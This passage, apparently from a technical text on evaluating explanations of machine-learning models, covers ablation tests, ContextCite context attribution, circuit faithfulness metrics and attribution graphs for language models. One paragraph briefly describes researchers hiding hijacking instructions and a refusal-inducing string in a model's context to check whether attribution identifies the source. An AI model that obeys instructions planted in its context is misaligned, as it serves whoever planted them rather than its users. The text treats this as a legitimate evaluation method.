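Percentiles are better than the minimum and maximum, which depend on how many explicands the tester used. For normal differences with this mean and spread, the lowest value is typically around −4.5 among 100 applicants and −6.0 among 1,000, while the 10th percentile stays near −2.1.

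The percentiles should come from local area scores. Joining the median outputs from each step gives a curve that may not match any applicant's. For the four applicants whose outputs collapsed suddenly, the median is 0.5 after two replacements, a value that none of their outputs ever took. It is better to plot real curves. *Twelve Tips for using Learning Curves in Health Professions Education Research* recommends showing individual curves side by side where possible, because even an average with confidence intervals can hide patterns that are visible in the individual curves. With thousands of explicands, the lender could plot the curves of those whose area scores fall at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

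Authors should also say what their error bars mean. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces an integrated gradients variant, reports most scores as a mean plus or minus half the width of a 95 percent bootstrap interval, which shows uncertainty about the mean. For one measure it gives the median and half the interquartile range instead, and warns that this shows dispersion and is not a confidence interval. Without such a note, readers could easily confuse the two.

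A win rate counts a win by 0.01 as much as a win by 5, so the tester should also report the typical size of wins and losses. The tester should count each tie as half a win. With 1,000 applicants, a win rate of 60 percent is accurate to within about 3 percentage points.

Separate curves for subgroups can reveal failures like the one for applicants with short credit histories. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposes averaging each quality measure within groups and testing whether the means differ. It warns that a doctor who relies on explanations could make systematically worse decisions for one group of patients. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) examines how closely simpler explanation models reproduce the original model's predictions. The match was generally worst for a minority group, though which group varied with the dataset and the models.

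A significance test alone can miss a large gap in a small group and flag a trivial one in a large group. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) reports the largest gap between any group and the average. This can understate the differences between groups, because each group is part of the average. If two groups of equal size score 0.9 and 0.4, they are 0.5 apart, but each is only 0.25 from the average. Reporting each group's mean and size avoids this. Besides groups defined by age or sex, a lender should consider groups defined by the prediction, such as refusals, close decisions and cases that later proved wrong.

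Even a detailed breakdown only narrows the group the applicant belongs to, so it should come with her own curve and the curves from random orders of her features. In the example, she is at the 17th percentile, and B's explanation did better than A's for her, even though the lender had good reason to choose A.

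## Ablation tests on language models: one prompt or many

A lender might give a language model an applicant's whole file and ask it a question in plain English. The explicand is then a prompt and the output is text. To run an ablation test, the lender has to turn the output into a number and decide which pieces of the prompt to remove.

Language models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The usual measure is the log-probability of the original response. If *C* is the context (here the file), *Q* the question and *R* the response, with tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, then

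$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The tester feeds the original response back to the model before and after each ablation and computes the natural log of its probability, without generating any new text. A fall of 5 means the response has become about 148 times less likely, but does not show what the model would have written instead.

An ablation test can remove tokens, sentences, retrieved passages or components inside the network, and this choice affects the result. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures how much pairs of language models agree on which parts of a prompt matter for yes-or-no questions. Agreement was 0.451 when the test removed sentences and 0.168 when it removed single words.

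### Removing sources from the context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the context into sources, usually sentences, and score each by how much it contributed to the response. To check the scores, they delete the *k* highest-scoring sources and compute

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q).$$

This is the comprehensiveness measure from *ERASER*, applied to a whole response. They also delete random sets of sources, add up the scores of the sources that remain, and measure how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the resulting probabilities. The sets vary in size, unlike those in the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, so adding a constant to every score can change the result.

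ContextCite deletes random sets of sources, typically about half of them at a time, and fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response based on which sources are present. The fit sets most weights to zero, and the nonzero weights are the attributions. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Random deletion helps when sources contain the same information. Suppose the lender asks for the applicant's monthly income and the model answers "$4,000", which appears on both her payslip and a letter from her employer. The log-probabilities are invented.

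| What the file still contains | Log-probability of "$4,000" |
| --- | --- |
| Payslip and letter | −0.1 |
| Payslip only | −0.2 |
| Letter only | −0.2 |
| Neither | −5.1 |

Deleting one source at a time gives each a score of 0.1. A linear fit to all four rows gives each a score of 2.5, the average of its effect with the other source present (0.1) and absent (4.9). The drop is 0.1 when the top source is removed (*k* = 1) and 5.0 when both are removed (*k* = 2), so a tester who removed only the top source might conclude that the model had ignored the file.

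Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They scored each sentence of a response separately and averaged the scores, so even the result for one prompt can be an average. They then compared averages over the examples. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative they tried. Scores based on the model's attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

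In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in the context that hijacked the response, so they knew which source was responsible. ContextCite ranked that source first more than 95 percent of the time. In one apparent failure, the researchers had inserted a string of characters into an article about Tupper Lake in New York to make the model refuse to summarize it. ContextCite gave the top rank instead to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the inserted string, so the researchers' expected answer was wrong.

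Later papers report methods that do better on average, though not on every prompt. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures the drop in average log-likelihood instead of the total. In one comparison, removing the top three segments produced a drop of 0.917 for its own method, 0.879 for SHAP, 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random segments. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes sentences cumulatively and measures the area under the curve, as in a deletion test on images. Its method, CAGE, improved on simpler versions of five attribution methods in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11 percent on average.

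*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether deleting a passage can show if a model used it or answered from training. Across six models, deleting one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, tested on only one model, scored 0.507 (confidence interval 0.413 to 0.605). If the model can produce the same answer from another passage or from memory, deleting the passage it used barely lowers the answer's probability.

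A small drop is therefore hard to interpret, and rescaling can hide how small it is. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a deletion method by converting positive drops into shares of their total. With *k* sources, it labels a source as support from the context if its share is at least 1/*k*, and otherwise attributes that part of the answer to the model's own knowledge. A source with a drop of 0.001 gets a share of 1 if no other source has a positive drop, even though deleting it changes almost nothing.

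### Broken sentences and alternative answers

Replacing an applicant's age leaves her other features unchanged, but deleting words can change the meaning of the words that remain. Deleting "not" from "She has not missed a payment" leaves a false statement in the file. Deleting whole sentences avoids most of these changes in meaning, but it may remove the name that a later "she" refers to, and it moves all the following text to earlier positions. In one of the datasets used for ContextCite, a document's title is removed only when all of the document's sentences are gone, so deleting the last remaining sentence also removes the title.

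CAGE's tests replace each token of a sentence with an end-of-sequence token. This keeps the later text in place, but these tokens normally mark where a text ends, so the resulting prompt is a strange input.

The original response can also give the model information that the tester removed. Suppose the model writes two sentences that both mention $4,000. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the first sentence in place when they score the second, so the model can copy the figure from it even after the payslip and the letter are gone, and the score drops only slightly. This small drop correctly describes how the model produces the second sentence, but a reader who wants to trace the figure back to a document needs a method that also follows influence through the generated text, as CAGE tries to do.

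One prompt can also have many possible responses. "$4,000" and "She earns $4,000 a month" give the same answer, but an ablation could make the first less likely merely by making the second more likely. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) samples 500 responses to a prompt and explains the most frequent one, which avoids explaining an unusual one but still tests only one wording. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* also has the model write a new response after the ablation and compares its meaning with the original's. For the loan question, this would show whether the income changed or only the phrasing. But if the model samples its words at random, the meaning can vary between runs even without an ablation, so the tester should generate several responses both before and after.

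### Scoring a circuit over many prompts

Researchers also ablate parts of the model itself. Most language models are transformers, which consist of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process each position separately. A circuit is a set of such components, or of connections between them, that researchers believe performs a particular task. They test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the output stays the same.

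The most studied circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Kevin Wang and colleagues identified it in 2023 in GPT-2, an early language model. Let *d* be the logit difference, which is the log of how many times more likely the model makes "Mary" than "John". The faithfulness score is

$$\frac{\text{mean } d \text{ with only the circuit intact}}{\text{mean } d \text{ of the full model}} \times 100\%.$$

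The researchers replaced the activity of each head outside the circuit with its average activity on sentences with three different names, which give no clue to the right answer. The circuit scored 87 percent.

This test removes the same components from the model for every prompt, so it resembles shared-order ablation more than an average of local tests. That suits a claim about how the model performs a task in general.

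Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the procedure and got very different scores:

- Ablating connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially.
- Using activity from a single other sentence, instead of an average over many, lowered it.
- Ablating at every position in the text, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.

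The version closest to the original claim, which ablates connections and respects positions, had a median well above 100 percent.

Part of the reason is that the ablation helps define the task. Replacing a component's activity with zeros removes everything it contributes, including information common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next, while replacing it with averages keeps that common information. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are *x*'s. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. This connection belongs to the circuit if ablation means zeros, but not if it means activity from another input. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit defined by zeros and found that they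 missed part of it. All three methods themselves use activity from another input, and they perfectly recovered the circuit defined that way.

The score also varied greatly between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. It can get this high when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, as in the second of these invented prompts.

| | Full model | Circuit | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
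| First prompt | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Second prompt | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.05 | 1.9 | 93% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 340% |

Kevin Wang's group averaged over prompts before dividing to get a percentage. Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt first, and then averaging, gave much higher percentages. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts, and recommend that researchers also report the worst cases.

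*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that scores varied widely even when each prompt had its own circuit of a fixed size, and that adding connections to a circuit could make it less faithful. The same thing happens in the insertion curve for the four-feature model, where outputs of 2, 5, 6 and 4.5 correspond to scores of 44, 111, 133 and 100 percent. The set of three features reproduces the output less well than the set of two. Scores far from 100 percent also occur in real models. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 348 percent for one circuit and 7 percent for another.

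Researchers also want to know whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt works on another. For this comparison, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) first resamples 200 test prompts repeatedly to estimate how much a circuit's average score changes by chance, so that researchers don't mistake noise for a failure to transfer.

### Components that compensate

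Removing one of two redundant input features leaves the other's value unchanged, but ablating a component inside a network may change the activity of other components, because later layers receive the output of earlier ones. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so could make it more robust to damage.

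Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the correct word. When the head is removed, later heads add 1.5 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.5. This small drop suggests that the model can do without the head, but it understates how much the head contributed to the original output.

In the task with John and Mary, three heads copy the correct name to the output. Some later heads normally lower the score of the word that the model is about to predict. When researchers ablate the copying heads, these later heads lower the score less, which compensates for part of the ablation's effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of this compensation to two of the later heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of ablating individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. When many of the heads in later layers were ablated,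 the rest of the model compensated, but only partly. A tester therefore cannot correct every result by a fixed amount, but can compare a head's direct contribution with the change in output after its removal to see how much the rest of the model compensated on that prompt.

### Attribution graphs for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite approach to studying circuits and explains one output on one prompt. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features that people can often interpret. Only a small fraction of these features are active at a time. For the chosen prompt, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder, hold the model's attention patterns fixed, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The result is an attribution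 graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

With the correction, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match holds by construction, as efficiency does, so it is not evidence that the individual contributions are right. Without either the correction or the fixed attention, the substitute for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts.

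The researchers therefore check a graph by intervening on the original model. They usually suppress a group of features by reversing the sign of their activity, then see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph shows one path for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

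Ameisen and colleagues explain that some of these checks can hardly fail. If the graph shows feature A directly exciting feature B, suppressing A almost has to weaken B, because attention is fixed and the remaining connection is linear. Checking whether the effect continues from B to a third feature and to the output is more informative.

They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' influence scores for pairs of features had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They separately tested whether the substitute reacts to changes as the original does. The reactions were reasonably similar one layer after the change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

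The paper is candid about other limits:

- **Attention.** The graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular words. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features for text following "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.
- **Missing parts.** Corrections for the transcoder's errors appear in the graph without causes of their own. For a garbled request to write malware, they made it impossible to trace why the model refused.
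- **Inactive features.** A response may depend on a feature staying silent, such as one for being unable to answer, but graphs normally include only active features.
- **Coarse checks.** The researchers usually suppress several features at once, try different layers, and report the layer with the largest effect.

For a fair comparison, researchers should run the same layer search on random features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses random sets with the same number of features in each layer as the set under test. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that ablating the features and paths in its graphs changed the output much more than ablating random ones.

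Holding attention fixed also prevents some of the compensation that would follow an ordinary ablation. The researchers prevent more of it by holding the MLP outputs fixed in the layers where they intervene. The checks therefore show what a change would do if much of the model could not compensate for it.

Several groups have since built their own versions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, report that these reproduced many of the original findings. When a small Google model completed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", its graph showed a path through features for Texas, along with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. But error corrections often blocked the tracing. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two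 numbers. Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. The graphs instead show features for particular combinations of digits, and researchers may be able to see the regular structure only by studying many related prompts together.

Critics have focused on the substitute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph explains the substitute, and explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful to it. Matching outputs don't show that it is, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a stricter check that replaces the MLPs in three ways: one at a time, all together with clean inputs, and all together with each layer's errors passing to the next. A substitute that copied each MLP's computation exactly would give similar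 results in all three cases.

A substitute can also fail on one prompt and work on a closely related one. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a language model but kept the transcoder from before the change. It compared two measures of how much of a graph runs through features rather than error corrections. The stricter measure, which gives credit only for complete explanations, fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the changed fact, while the one that gives partial credit fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about related facts that had not changed, neither measure changed noticeably. An average over many prompts would barely have shown the damage, so anyone relying on a graph should check both measures for that prompt.
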